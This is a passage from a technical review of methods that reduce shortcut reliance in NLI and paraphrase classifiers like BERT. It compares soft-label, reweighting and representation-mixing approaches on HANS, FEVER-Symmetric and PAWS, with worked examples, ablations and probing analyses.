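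Any improvement on HANS must therefore come from what the student learns on the way to fitting its targets, and how it applies this to new sentences. A small example shows how two models can agree on all the training data and still differ elsewhere. Suppose there are two answers, "entailment" and "non-entailment", and the teacher's logit gap in favour of entailment is

$$3 \times \text{overlap} + 1 \times \text{structure} .$$

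Overlap is 1 if all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise and 0 otherwise. Structure is +1 if the grammar supports entailment and −1 otherwise. In the training data, structure is always +1 when overlap is 1. The bias model gives the true label a probability of 0.8 on the examples with overlap 1 and 0.5 on the rest.

| Example | Teacher's gap | Scaling factor | Student's target gap |
|---|---|---|---|
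| Overlap, structure +1 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| No overlap, structure +1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No overlap, structure −1 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

A student of the same form fits all three targets with coefficients of 0.3 for overlap and 0.5 for structure, and it agrees with the teacher on every training example. They disagree on the pair "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor", where overlap is 1 and structure is −1. The teacher's gap is 3 − 1 = 2, so it wrongly answers "entailment". The student's gap is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so it answers correctly.

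This result depends on the student adding the two kinds of evidence. A more flexible student could fit the same targets by learning to be less confident whenever there is overlap, while still answering "entailment". The loss doesn't favour either solution, so the outcome depends on which is easier to learn. The example also doesn't show that soft labels have an advantage over weights. Lower weights on the overlap examples would slow the growth of the overlap coefficient, and stopping training at the right time could give a similar model.

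### What the ablation shows

The most direct evidence on soft labels and weights comes from an ablation by Utama and colleagues, who tested parts of confidence regularization separately. In one version, the student trained on the teacher's unscaled probabilities, with no bias model. In another, it trained on hard labels, with each example weighted by the scaled probability of its true label, which is 0.475 for the inference pair. The figures are accuracies in percent.

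| Training | MNLI, in-distribution | HANS | Gain on HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 84.3 | 61.1 | – |
| Self-distillation only | 84.6 | 64.4 | 3.3 |
| Example reweighting only | 84.7 | 65.3 | 4.2 |
| Full method | 84.3 | 69.1 | 8.0 |

The full method scored 3.8 points higher on HANS than these weights alone. Utama and colleagues don't give the spread between runs for the two partial versions, but the standard deviation was just over one point for both ordinary BERT and the full method. If the partial versions varied about as much, the 3.8-point difference is probably real, while the 0.9-point difference between self-distillation and reweighting could be chance. Weighting achieved about half of the gain without soft labels, and in-distribution accuracy barely differed between the versions.

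The ablation used mild weights, so other weights might still match the full method. When the teacher ranks the true label first, the weight never falls below one third, even if the bias model solves the example with certainty. The weights can also be low for examples that could correct the shortcut. If an example breaks the overlap rule and the teacher gives its true label a probability of only 0.10, its weight is also about 0.10. Product of experts reweights examples far more strongly. With the same bias model, it matched the full method on HANS but lost some in-distribution accuracy.

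The ablation also removes both the soft labels and the teacher's probabilities from the reweighted student's training. Those probabilities raised accuracy on HANS by 3.3 points even without any information about shortcuts. In Du and colleagues' shuffling test, more than half of LTGR's gain on HANS also remained when the shortcut degrees were random. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to train a student on the teacher's unscaled probabilities and use the scaled ones only as example weights. The separate gains from self-distillation and reweighting add up to 7.5 points, close to the full method's 8.0, so this combination might do nearly as well without softening the labels of shortcut examples any further.

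## Does in-distribution accuracy have to fall?

In-distribution accuracy has to fall only if the shortcut carries information about the label that the task's own features lack. Neither MNLI nor Quora Question Pairs clearly shows such a loss. On MNLI, confidence regularization raised HANS accuracy by eight points without lowering MNLI accuracy, so the 3.3 points that SoftLE lost on MNLI were avoidable. On Quora, soft labels and weights lowered accuracy, but adding the right training examples improved PAWS accuracy without that loss.

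### When a loss is unavoidable

Suppose a label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A core feature (one that belongs to the task) agrees with the label 80% of the time, and a shortcut agrees with it 90% of the time. Given the label, the two features are independent. The shortcut is right and the core feature wrong in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of examples, and the reverse is true in 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%. The features therefore disagree in 26% of examples, and the most accurate rule is to follow the shortcut every time. The figures below are accuracies in percent.

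| Rule | In-distribution | Shortcut unrelated to the label | Shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the shortcut | 90 | 50 | 10 |
| Follow the core feature | 80 | 80 | 80 |

No training method can avoid the ten-point loss, because the core feature doesn't contain the missing information. A model could follow the core feature in only some of the disagreements, and it would then gain seven points on the reversed data for each point of in-distribution accuracy it lost.

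If the core feature agreed with the label 95% of the time, the most accurate rule would follow the core feature, and the shortcut would affect only how confident the model should be. If the core features determine the label completely, a model can stop using the shortcut without losing in-distribution accuracy.

A careful reader can tell whether "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The doctor paid the actor". But if a pair could reasonably be labelled neutral or contradiction, a "not" in the hypothesis may be the best clue to which label the crowd worker intended. The unavoidable loss of in-distribution accuracy depends on how common such ambiguous pairs are.

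In this example, unchanged in-distribution accuracy is a sign that a debiasing method hasn't worked. An accurate bias model gives the true label a probability of 0.9 when the shortcut is right and 0.1 when it is wrong. Weighting each training example by one minus that probability exactly cancels the shortcut, so a fully trained model follows the core feature and scores 80%. Product of experts learns the same rule. Confidence regularization never changes the teacher's ranking of the classes, so its student still follows the shortcut and scores 90%. SoftLE softens labels only where the two features agree and the teacher is 97% confident, so it doesn't change any answers either.

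A method can improve challenge-set accuracy without lowering in-distribution accuracy if the ordinary model made poor use of the core features, or if the challenge set contains inputs so rare in ordinary data that the answers to them barely affect accuracy there. HANS is an example of the second case. Only 2,419 of MNLI's 392,702 training pairs have a hypothesis made up entirely of words from the premise. If ordinary test data have a similar share, a model's answers to such pairs can change its accuracy by only about 0.6 percentage points.

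### Losses from too little data

Accuracy can fall even when the core features determine the label, as Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, showed. In their smallest example, the target and the shortcut are

$$y = 2z_1 + 2z_2 , \qquad s = z_1 + \alpha z_2 .$$

The only training example has $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so $s = 1$ and $y = 2$. Many linear models fit it, and training finds the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Without the shortcut, that model is $2z_1$, which gives $z_2$ no weight. With the shortcut, it is $z_1 + s$, because two weights of 1 have a smaller sum of squares than one weight of 2. Substituting for $s$ gives $2z_1 + \alpha z_2$.

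The shortcut helps whenever $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 4. At $\alpha = 2$, the model with the shortcut is exactly right about the effect of $z_2$, even though $z_2$ never varied in training, but at $\alpha = -2$ it does worse than the model without the shortcut. More varied training data would reveal the effect of $z_2$ directly.

Khani and Liang tested this with small training sets of 500 or 1,000 labelled examples. In the two image tasks, the shortcut was an extra input that they could leave out. In the comments, they replaced words such as "gay" and "black" with a neutral token. The figures are accuracies in percent, averaged over 50 runs.

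| Task | Shortcut | With shortcut | Without | Without, plus self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the left of two digits | Label of the right digit | 92.7 | 92.1 | 92.7 |
| Detect lipstick in CelebA | Whether the person wears earrings | 83.5 | 82.5 | 83.2 |
| Detect toxic comments | Identity terms | 90.1 | 89.0 | 89.6 |

The losses were about a point or less, and on the digits they shrank as the training set grew. Much of the lost accuracy was recovered by self-training, in which the model with the shortcut assigns labels to a large set of unlabelled examples and a new model without the shortcut trains on both those labels and the real ones.

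But some of the shortcut's influence returned along with the accuracy. On images whose two digits differed, accuracy was 53.4% with the shortcut and 64.1% without it, but only 56.7% after self-training. On the toxic comments, self-training didn't recover all of the lost accuracy. Khani and Liang attribute some of the remaining loss to biased annotations, such as a toxic label for "username is gay". A model that ignores identity terms can't predict such labels, and there is little reason to want it to.

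MNLI is far larger than these training sets, which should make this kind of loss smaller. But BERT has many more parameters than MNLI has examples, so the theory doesn't rule it out.

### Five methods against their baselines

He et al. compared SoftLE with four other methods. One of them, debiasing masks, changes neither labels nor inputs. In *Debiasing Masks*, Meissner, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) start with a BERT model that has already learned the task. They learn a score for each parameter, using a loss that gives less weight to shortcut examples, then set the parameters with low scores to zero and leave the rest unchanged.

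The table shows percentage-point changes in accuracy from ordinary BERT. For each method except SoftLE, it gives the changes from He and colleagues' baseline and from the baseline in an earlier paper. In the rows from Utama and colleagues, reweighting and product of experts use the automatic bias model.

| Method | Source of figures | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | Symmetric, version 1 | Symmetric, version 2 |
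|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example reweighting | He and colleagues | −3.1 | +6.2 | −1.0 | +6.6 | +2.7 |
| | Utama and colleagues | −3.1 | +7.1 | +1.6 | – | +2.5 |
| Product of experts | He and colleagues | −0.3 | +2.2 | −3.3 | +6.9 | +2.1 |
| | Utama and colleagues | −3.8 | +7.0 | −0.2 | – | +2.2 |
| Confidence regularization | He and colleagues | −0.2 | +6.7 | +0.8 | +5.4 | +4.0 |
| | Utama and colleagues | 0.0 | +8.0 | +0.6 | +2.6 | +1.8 |
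| Debiasing masks | He and colleagues | −2.7 | +6.3 | −1.0 | – | +2.7 |
| | Meissner and colleagues | −2.5 | +6.7 | −1.1 | – | +0.8 |
| SoftLE | He and colleagues | −3.3 | +5.7 | +1.9 | +5.2 | +4.7 |

On MNLI, SoftLE's accuracy fell from 84.5% to 81.2%. Reweighting did slightly better than SoftLE on both MNLI and HANS. Pairs like those in HANS are too rare in MNLI to explain a loss of three points, so SoftLE must have made the model worse at other pairs. The results for confidence regularization show that a model can improve on HANS without getting worse at other pairs.

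Debiasing masks lower in-distribution accuracy partly because they switch off parameters. When Meissner and colleagues pruned in the same way but with the ordinary loss function, MNLI accuracy still fell by 1.2 points, and HANS accuracy rose by 2.2.

SoftLE did much better on FEVER, although about half of its gain depended on starting with hard labels. Other methods also improved on FEVER. Some of these gains may come from handling the different mix of labels in FEVER's development set, so they are weaker evidence than the MNLI results for the claim that debiasing leaves in-distribution accuracy intact.

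### How far to trust the comparison

He and colleagues copied the results for the four other methods from earlier papers, choosing each method's best version, and compared them with their own BERT baseline. Using a different baseline can greatly change a method's apparent gain. Debiasing masks gained 0.8 points on the symmetric data against the BERT model that Meissner and colleagues trained, but 2.7 points against He and colleagues' weaker one. On the first symmetric set, the change of baseline raised confidence regularization's gain from 2.6 to 5.4 points.

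Some rows also seem to combine different experiments. The reweighting results on MNLI and HANS match Utama and colleagues' run with the automatic bias model, while the 64.9% on the second symmetric set matches a separate run by Du and colleagues. Reweighting raised FEVER accuracy by 1.6 points in Utama and colleagues' run, but He and colleagues' table shows a loss of one point. The two versions of product of experts differ even more, since one lost 0.3 points on MNLI and gained little on HANS, while the other lost 3.8 points on MNLI and gained 7.0 on HANS.

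Differences on the symmetric sets are also hard to distinguish from chance. With an accuracy of 65% on 712 pairs, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{0.65 \times 0.35 / 712} \approx 0.018 ,$$

or 1.8 points. If two models disagree about a fifth of the pairs, the standard error of the difference between them is about 1.7 points. SoftLE's advantage of 0.7 points over confidence regularization on the second set amounts to five pairs. By contrast, the FEVER development set has 16,664 pairs and a standard error of about 0.3 points, so in-distribution changes are easier to detect.

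HANS has 30,000 pairs, but they come from only 30 templates, and BERT models with nearly the same MNLI accuracy can score very differently on it. The spread between training runs therefore matters more than the number of pairs when judging a HANS result. Utama and colleagues averaged five runs and measured that spread, so their result for confidence regularization is the best evidence in the table that a model can improve on HANS without losing in-distribution accuracy.

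### A newer comparison: DBR

Mengnan Du, who worked on LTGR and SoftLE, also worked on a more recent method, divergence-based regularization. *DBR* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the hard labels and adds a penalty when a prediction depends too much on a few words.

They find the three words with the most influence on each prediction, using integrated gradients. A small bias model then tries to predict the label from those words alone. The more its probabilities vary between classes, the more likely the method is to hide the words during training. BERT makes one prediction for the original text and another for the masked text, and the loss is

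$$\ell = H(y, p_{\text{orig}}) + \lambda\, \mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{masked}}, p_{\text{orig}}) ,$$

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are. Suppose there are two classes and the model gives the correct one 0.95 with the word "not" visible and 0.55 without it. The divergence is 0.119, and with $\lambda = 1.5$ it adds 0.18 to a hard-label loss of only 0.05. The model can reduce this penalty by becoming less confident about the original text or by learning to get the answer from the remaining words.

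| Test data | BERT | DBR |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI development, mismatched | 84.5 | 84.5 |
| HANS | 62.4 | 68.6 |
| MNLI-hard | 77.0 | 78.8 |
| FEVER development | 85.6 | 86.4 |
| FEVER-Symmetric, version 1 | 55.1 | 59.2 |
| FEVER-Symmetric, version 2 | 63.1 | 66.4 |
| Quora development | 91.0 | 90.7 |
| PAWS | 33.5 | 41.8 |

By these percentages, DBR also appears to have gained about six points on HANS without losing accuracy on MNLI. However, several of the BERT figures match those of earlier papers exactly, so Li and colleagues may have borrowed them. The results also depend on which words the method hides. When it hid the three words in every example, accuracy was 83.9% on MNLI and 67.4% on HANS, and there was no gain on the first symmetric set.

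### Quora and PAWS

Quora Question Pairs has a much stronger overlap shortcut than MNLI. Utama and colleagues found that their overlap bias model solved almost 80% of the training examples. It gave the correct label a probability above 0.8 in 53% of them, compared with 12% for MNLI.

Most of the soft labels are therefore close to uniform. If the teacher gives the correct class a probability of 0.98, the target is 0.69 at a bias weight of 0.8 and 0.55 at a bias weight of 0.95. Utama and colleagues suggest that such targets contain too little information for the student to reach full accuracy on ordinary questions. The table shows accuracy in percent for each kind of pair.

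| Method | Quora, paraphrases | Quora, non-paraphrases | PAWS, paraphrases | PAWS, non-paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 88.4 | 92.5 | 96.9 | 9.8 |
| Confidence regularization | 85.0 | 91.5 | 91.0 | 19.8 |
| Product of experts | 80.8 | 93.5 | 71.0 | 49.9 |
| Learned-mixin | 77.5 | 91.9 | 69.7 | 51.7 |

Confidence regularization lowered accuracy on Quora's paraphrases by 3.4 points, less than half the drop with product of experts. But it raised accuracy on the PAWS non-paraphrases by only 10 points, compared with 40 for product of experts. This resembles the two-feature example, where the model trained with confidence regularization kept its accuracy because it still relied on the shortcut.

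Product of experts' gain overstates its improvement, because the model also answered "non-paraphrase" more often and its accuracy on the PAWS paraphrases fell by 26 points. Averaging accuracy on paraphrases and non-paraphrases gives 53.4% for BERT, 55.4% for confidence regularization and 60.5% for product of experts, compared with 50% for guessing.

Li and colleagues found a similar pattern. Reweighting lost 5.8 points on Quora and reached 57.4% on PAWS, while confidence regularization lost 2.0 points and reached 43.0%. DBR lost only 0.3 points, but its PAWS accuracy was also low. Always answering "non-paraphrase" would score about 69% on the Quora part of PAWS, more than any of these methods did.

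Adding PAWS pairs to the training data let Zhang and colleagues' model improve on PAWS without losing accuracy on Quora, so the loss on Quora isn't a limit of the task or of BERT. Soft labels also worked better when the training data included PAWS pairs. When Utama and colleagues added 2,500 PAWS examples to the Quora training data, confidence regularization reached 77.05% on the remaining PAWS pairs, against 71.63% for ordinary BERT. Changing labels or weights can't easily replace these examples, because the original data contain few cases that show why word order matters.

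### Annealing

Product of experts loses in-distribution accuracy mostly on the shortcut examples. Utama and colleagues could restore that accuracy by adding the bias model's predictions back at test time, but HANS accuracy then returned to its original level. Annealing is a compromise between the two. At step $t$ of $T$, the power applied to the bias model's probabilities is

$$\alpha_t = 1 - \frac{t(1-a)}{T} ,$$

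which falls steadily from 1 to $a$. Suppose the bias model gives three classes the probabilities 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01. The table shows the weight that reweighting gives an example if the label is the first class, which the shortcut predicts, or the second.

| Power | Weight if the shortcut is right | Weight if the shortcut is wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 33 |
| 0.8 | 0.07 | 0.96 | 15 |
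| 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.92 | 7 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |

In Utama and colleagues' experiments, annealing with $a = 0.8$ raised product of experts' F1 score for Quora's paraphrases from 77.4 to 80.7, but lowered the score for PAWS non-paraphrases from 69.4 to 59.8. For reweighting on MNLI, annealing raised accuracy on both MNLI and HANS, though the HANS increase, from 68.6% to 69.7%, could be due to chance.

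Lowering $a$ for reweighting on Quora reduced performance on PAWS. The compromise was still reasonable at $a = 0.6$, and at $a = 0$ performance returned to that of ordinary BERT.

Confidence regularization might not fall back as far. At $a = 0$, every bias weight in a three-class task ends at one third, so the student still trains on a slightly flattened version of the teacher's probabilities. This is close to plain self-distillation, which gained 3.3 points on HANS without a bias model. Utama and colleagues tested the full range of $a$ only for reweighting.

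### When the two accuracies move in opposite directions

Many studies have found that models with higher in-distribution accuracy also do better on out-of-distribution data. Teney, Oh and colleagues found exceptions in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022). Their main dataset was Camelyon17, which contains tissue images from several hospitals, with one hospital held out for testing. They took ten trained networks and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten epochs. For most of the networks, longer retraining slightly raised in-distribution accuracy and lowered accuracy at the held-out hospital.

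The inverse relation disappeared when the researchers pooled the networks and kept only those trained for ten epochs. Earlier studies may have missed it because they selected models in this way, or because they discarded models with lower in-distribution accuracy. Four of five further datasets, including Waterbirds, also showed an inverse relation to some extent.

Teney and colleagues also prove that adding a shortcut to a linear model can lower its error on in-distribution data and raise it on out-of-distribution data. The proof assumes that the core features leave some noise in the target unexplained, so the shortcut can improve the prediction, as in the example with two features. They also note that methods with extra knowledge of the task have exceeded both their best in-distribution and their best out-of-distribution accuracy on Camelyon17, so their experiments don't show that losing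 in-distribution accuracy is unavoidable.

Label noise can also reverse the relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images, with the geographic region as a shortcut for what the image showed. With clean labels, networks that were more accurate in-distribution were also more accurate on new regions. When the researchers added label noise with a probability of 0.5, networks that fitted every training label showed the opposite pattern, with higher in-distribution accuracy accompanying lower accuracy on new regions. Among networks whose training stopped before they fitted all the noisy labels, the relation was still positive, though weaker.

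To fit a wrong label, a network has to use features that are irrelevant to the task, and the more of them it uses, the more ways a shift in the data can change its predictions. Sanyal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a linear classifier's error on shifted data grows with the number of irrelevant features it uses. More data didn't help in their simulations, because at a fixed noise rate a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorize.

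Memorized noise probably explains little of SoftLE's accuracy loss on MNLI, because MNLI's labels are far less noisy than half-random ones and researchers usually stop training BERT before it has fitted every example. Memorized noise is a greater risk in long training runs and in methods that put extra weight on examples the bias model gets wrong, since some of those examples are mislabeled.

### Losses on other shortcuts

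A debiased model can keep its in-distribution accuracy and still get worse on examples that go against a different shortcut. Meissner and colleagues collected the MNLI development examples whose hypothesis contains a negation word but whose label is "entailment". Ordinary BERT got 78.5% of them right. Debiasing masks with the automatic bias model raised HANS accuracy to 68.7% but lowered accuracy on the negation examples to 75.6%. Retraining the whole model with the same kind of bias model gave 74.8% on the negation examples. With a hypothesis-only bias model, the masks scored 79.0% on these examples but only 64.3% on HANS.

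Khani and Liang's theory suggests one reason, which is that a model divides its weight between two shortcuts that point the same way in the training data, so removing one can increase the weight on the other. In an example with one training point, the weight on the remaining shortcut rises from 2/3 to 1. In their lipstick task, they measured accuracy with the earrings input set to whichever value made the model do worse. It was 68.5% with hair colour as an input and 66.7% without it.

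Testing on other datasets for the same task can reveal such losses. Utama and colleagues tested their MNLI models on four such datasets. The model trained with the overlap bias model gained 1.2 and 1.4 points on two and lost 0.5 and 0.6 points on the others, even though its MNLI accuracy was unchanged. The model trained with the automatic bias model, which detects several shortcuts at once, improved on all four, by 1.1 points on average.

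## Is the shortcut removed, or only the confidence lowered?

Label-side debiasing changes some of a model's answers as well as its confidence, but it doesn't remove the shortcut. BERT models trained with confidence regularization do better than ordinary BERT models on challenge sets, yet the shortcut is usually easier to detect in their internal representations. The direct evidence comes from small language classifiers, so it's unclear whether the same holds for large language models.

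Soft labels train a model to be less confident on shortcut examples, which it can do without changing how it decides. Suppose a two-class model wrongly gives a probability of 0.95 that "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The doctor paid the actor", because every word of the second sentence appears in the first. Halving the model's logits lowers this probability to 0.81, but the model still answers "entailment", and its answers to all other examples stay the same too.

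A higher score on HANS normally means that some of the model's answers have changed, but with a three-class model this can depend on how the classes are converted to two labels. Suppose a model gives entailment 0.45, neutral 0.35 and contradiction 0.20. Taking the top class gives "entailment", while adding the neutral and contradiction probabilities gives "non-entailment", at 0.55. With the second method, lower confidence alone could raise accuracy on the pairs that have high word overlap but no entailment.

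A more direct test is to alter the shortcut in an input and see whether the model's answer changes. Researchers can also test the model on datasets with other shortcuts, or look for the shortcut in its internal representations.

### Better calibration

Expected calibration error measures how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. It sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and averages the mismatch, giving larger bins more weight:

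$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\big| ,$$

where bin $m$ holds $n_m$ of the $n$ predictions. Suppose a model makes 60 predictions with a confidence of 0.95 and gets 90% of them right, and 40 with a confidence of 0.70 and gets 60% right. Its error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 points.

Utama and colleagues measured this error on the two MNLI development sets.

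| Method | MNLI, matched | MNLI, mismatched |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| Product of experts | 7.7 | 7.6 |
| Learned-mixin | 9.9 | 9.5 |
| Confidence regularization | 5.4 | 5.6 |

Confidence regularization cut calibration error by about a third or more, but a model can be perfectly calibrated and still rely entirely on a shortcut. In Waterbirds, the background matches the bird in 95% of the training images. A model that used only the background and always gave its answer a probability of 0.95 would have no calibration error on similar data. On a test set where half the backgrounds were misleading, its accuracy would fall to 50% and its calibration error would rise to 45 points.

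The comparison with product of experts also suggests that calibration and shortcut reliance are separate. Both methods reached about 69% on HANS, but product of experts improved calibration much less.

Utama and colleagues also looked at confidence on HANS pairs where the shortcut fails because the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise but doesn't follow from it. The debiased model was less confident than BERT on these pairs, and its more confident answers were more likely to be right. This is better evidence about whether the shortcut was removed than calibration on MNLI. But the debiased model was trained on less confident targets when words overlap, so some of its lower confidence may come from detecting the overlap itself.

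### Altering the shortcut

In the most direct test of a method that changes training labels, Du and colleagues planted a quotation mark, and it still determined most of the LTGR model's answers.

Li, Evtimov and colleagues used a similar test for images in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023). Many training photographs of cartons in ImageNet, a large dataset with 1,000 classes, have a Chinese watermark across the middle, but none in the validation set do. They added a transparent watermark to every validation image and compared each model's answers before and after. The table shows changes in percentage points. The first four models use the ResNet-50 architecture.

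| Model | Accuracy, all classes | Accuracy, cartons | Probability of "carton" for cartons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −26.7 | +40 | +42.5 |
| Cutout | −18.0 | +32 | +38.1 |
| Mixup | −18.6 | +38 | +39.8 |
| CutMix | −14.8 | +22 | +29.6 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | −4.4 | +12 | +1.8 |

Mixup blends two images and their labels, so it trains on soft labels. Cutout blanks out part of an image and keeps the hard label. Both lost nearly the same amount of accuracy overall, so soft labels made no obvious difference here. CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another and mixes the labels, did better than both. None of the three is label-side debiasing, since they all change the inputs and don't target the watermark.

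CLIP, a model trained on captioned images from the web, classified the photographs without any training on ImageNet. On carton photographs, the watermark raised the probability CLIP gave to "carton" by less than two percentage points but raised its accuracy by 12. A small change in confidence can therefore come with a larger change in answers. The carton class has only 50 validation images, so the 12-point increase amounts to six photographs.

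### Transfer to other datasets

If training against one shortcut teaches a model more about inference, the model should also improve on inference datasets collected in other ways. In their second paper, Utama and colleagues tested MNLI models on four of these without tuning any settings for them. SICK has simple sentences based on image and video descriptions, and SciTail is based on science questions. RTE combines three early entailment datasets, and the GLUE diagnostic set contains pairs that test specific kinds of reasoning. The table shows BERT's accuracy and how many percentage points it changed with confidence regularization.

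| Dataset | BERT | Overlap bias model | Automatic bias model | Automatic, with annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICK | 55.2 | +1.2 | +3.0 | +2.1 |
| RTE | 63.6 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| GLUE diagnostic | 58.6 | −0.6 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| SciTail | 65.4 | +1.4 | +0.4 | +1.0 |

Only the automatic bias model raised all four scores, although it had done slightly worse on HANS. Utama and colleagues conclude that handling several shortcuts at once gives better overall robustness, and they cite a similar finding for reading comprehension.

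Lowering confidence alone wouldn't change any of these accuracies, so the models must have changed some of their decisions. But most of the accuracy changes are small. The diagnostic set has about 1,100 pairs, so a gain of 0.4 points is four or five pairs.

Accuracy on a new dataset also doesn't show which shortcuts a model still uses. If word overlap also predicts entailment in RTE, a model that relies on it less could lose accuracy there without reasoning any worse. A small loss on a new dataset is therefore harder to interpret than a gain.

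### Can a probe still find the shortcut?

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the input from a model's internal representation. Mendelson and Belinkov used linear probes on BERT's final summary of each sentence pair. One probe predicted whether all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. Half of its examples had this property, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

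Accuracy alone is a weak measure, because a probe might eventually learn a property that the representation barely shows. Mendelson and Belinkov therefore measured how quickly the probe learned. The probe trains on a first batch of examples, predicts the next batch, adds it to its training data and continues. Each label costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the probe gave it. A random guess costs one bit per label. The compression is

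$$C = \frac{\text{bits needed by guessing}}{\text{bits needed by the probe}} ,$$

so a higher value means that the property is easier to extract. For 18,542 labels, the size of the overlap probe's training set, a compression of 3.2 means about 5,800 bits and a compression of 4.6 about 4,000.

The results below are for MNLI. Confidence regularization used the automatic bias model, and the last two methods used TinyBERT, a very small version of BERT.

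| Model | Overlap, compression | Overlap, probe accuracy (%) | Unbroken stretch, compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | 59.7 | 1.4 |
| Pretrained BERT | 1.9 | 77.4 | 1.9 |
| BERT trained on MNLI | 3.2 | 88.8 | 3.2 |
| Confidence regularization | 4.6 | 92.3 | 4.3 |
| Product of experts | 3.6 | 90.9 | 3.9 |
| Example reweighting | 4.8 | 93.6 | 4.6 |

Ordinary training made overlap easier to extract, and every debiasing method made it easier still. The reweighting method raises the usual weight $1-b_y$ to a power $\gamma$. When Mendelson and Belinkov strengthened the debiasing by raising $\gamma$ from 1 to 4, compression also rose.

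The pattern isn't universal. On SNLI, confidence regularization lowered the compression for overlap from 4.6 to 4.2 and for unbroken stretches from 5.4 to 4.4. It also raised accuracy on the non-entailment overlap pairs in HANS from 48.4% to 62.0%. On FEVER, it changed almost nothing. The compression for negation words went from 2.97 to 3.03, and accuracy on FEVER-Symmetric went from 56.0% to 56.2%.

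Mendelson and Belinkov also compared models across methods and found that those with larger gains on challenge sets tended to encode the shortcut more strongly. Six of their seven correlations were positive, between 0.29 and 0.76. But each covers only six to eight models, and none would be significant at the 5% level on its own. The consistent rise in shortcut encoding over ordinary BERT on MNLI is stronger evidence.

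Most MNLI pairs with complete overlap are entailments, so the increase could come from the probe detecting the model's answer. Mendelson and Belinkov checked this by looking at each label separately and found the same trends. The increase also seems specific to the shortcuts, because debiased models were close to ordinary BERT on nine other properties, such as the tense of the main verb or whether the subject is singular or plural.

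The targets used in confidence regularization may encourage the model to represent the shortcut. Overlap pairs labelled "entailment" get less certain targets than other entailments, so a student that detects overlap can match its targets better. This can't be the full explanation, because reweighting keeps hard labels and had a similar effect.

A probe can show that information is present in a model's representation, but not that the model uses it to decide. To avoid being misled by overlap, a model may need to detect it and give it less weight. Mendelson and Belinkov accept that more extractable shortcuts aren't necessarily bad, but their results rule out that these methods work by deleting the shortcut from the representation.

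### InterpoLL: changing the representation directly

If softer labels leave the shortcut in the representation, another option is to weaken it there. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, introduced a method called InterpoLL that does this while keeping hard labels. TinyBERT first trains on the task and serves as the bias model. The examples it gets right form the majority, and those it gets wrong form the minority. Whenever the main model trains on a majority example $x_i$, it also encodes a random minority example $x_j$ of the same class and uses the mixture

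$$z_i = (1-\lambda)\,f(x_i) + \lambda f(x_j) ,$$

where $f$ gives the internal representation and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 0.5.

For instance, the bamboo-stick hypothesis could be paired with a contradiction that has no negation word. If the feature for "not" has strength 1 in the first representation and 0 in the second, then with $\lambda = 0.3$ its strength in the mixture is 0.7. The target is still "contradiction", so the model has to rely more on what the two examples share.

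Korakakis and colleagues compared InterpoLL with confidence regularization on BERT. The figures are accuracies in percent, averaged over five runs. The stress tests for MNLI include distractions such as irrelevant negations.

| Test data | Ordinary BERT | Confidence regularization | InterpoLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.9 | 84.7 | 84.6 |
| HANS | 62.4 | 71.9 | 75.6 |
| MNLI stress tests | 62.9 | 62.5 | 66.5 |
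| FEVER | 88.4 | 87.1 | 87.8 |
| FEVER-Symmetric | 55.9 | 62.4 | 68.7 |
| Quora | 90.2 | 89.8 | 89.8 |
| PAWS | 33.8 | 52.7 | 56.9 |

InterpoLL was better on every challenge set, with nearly the same in-distribution accuracy. Confidence regularization gained 9.5 points on HANS but nothing on the stress tests, which suggests that its improvement was specific to overlap. On PAWS, though, even InterpoLL scored lower than a model that always answered "non-paraphrase".

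Korakakis and colleagues also repeated the probing experiment on MNLI. The table gives compression, with the standard deviation over runs.

| Shortcut | Ordinary BERT | Confidence regularization | InterpoLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 2.9 ± 0.3 | 4.5 ± 0.3 | 2.7 ± 0.3 |
| Unbroken stretch | 2.5 ± 0.3 | 4.2 ± 0.3 | 2.5 ± 0.3 |
| Negation | 2.7 ± 0.3 | 3.2 ± 0.6 | 2.5 ± 0.2 |

Of the 11 methods Korakakis and colleagues tested, confidence regularization had the highest compression for the first two shortcuts, meaning it made them easiest to extract. This agrees with Mendelson and Belinkov's results on MNLI. InterpoLL's compression was close to that of ordinary BERT, and the differences were no larger than the spread between runs. Korakakis and colleagues describe this as a reduction in shortcut features, but a more cautious reading is that InterpoLL improves accuracy without making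 the shortcut easier to extract.

Some of the other figures need checking. Product of experts and Just Train Twice have identical probing results, including standard deviations, for all three shortcuts, so one set may be a copying error. In another experiment, making 5% of the training labels wrong cut ordinary BERT's accuracy on MNLI from 84.9% to 41.8%, a surprisingly large drop for so little noise.

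### Several shortcuts at once

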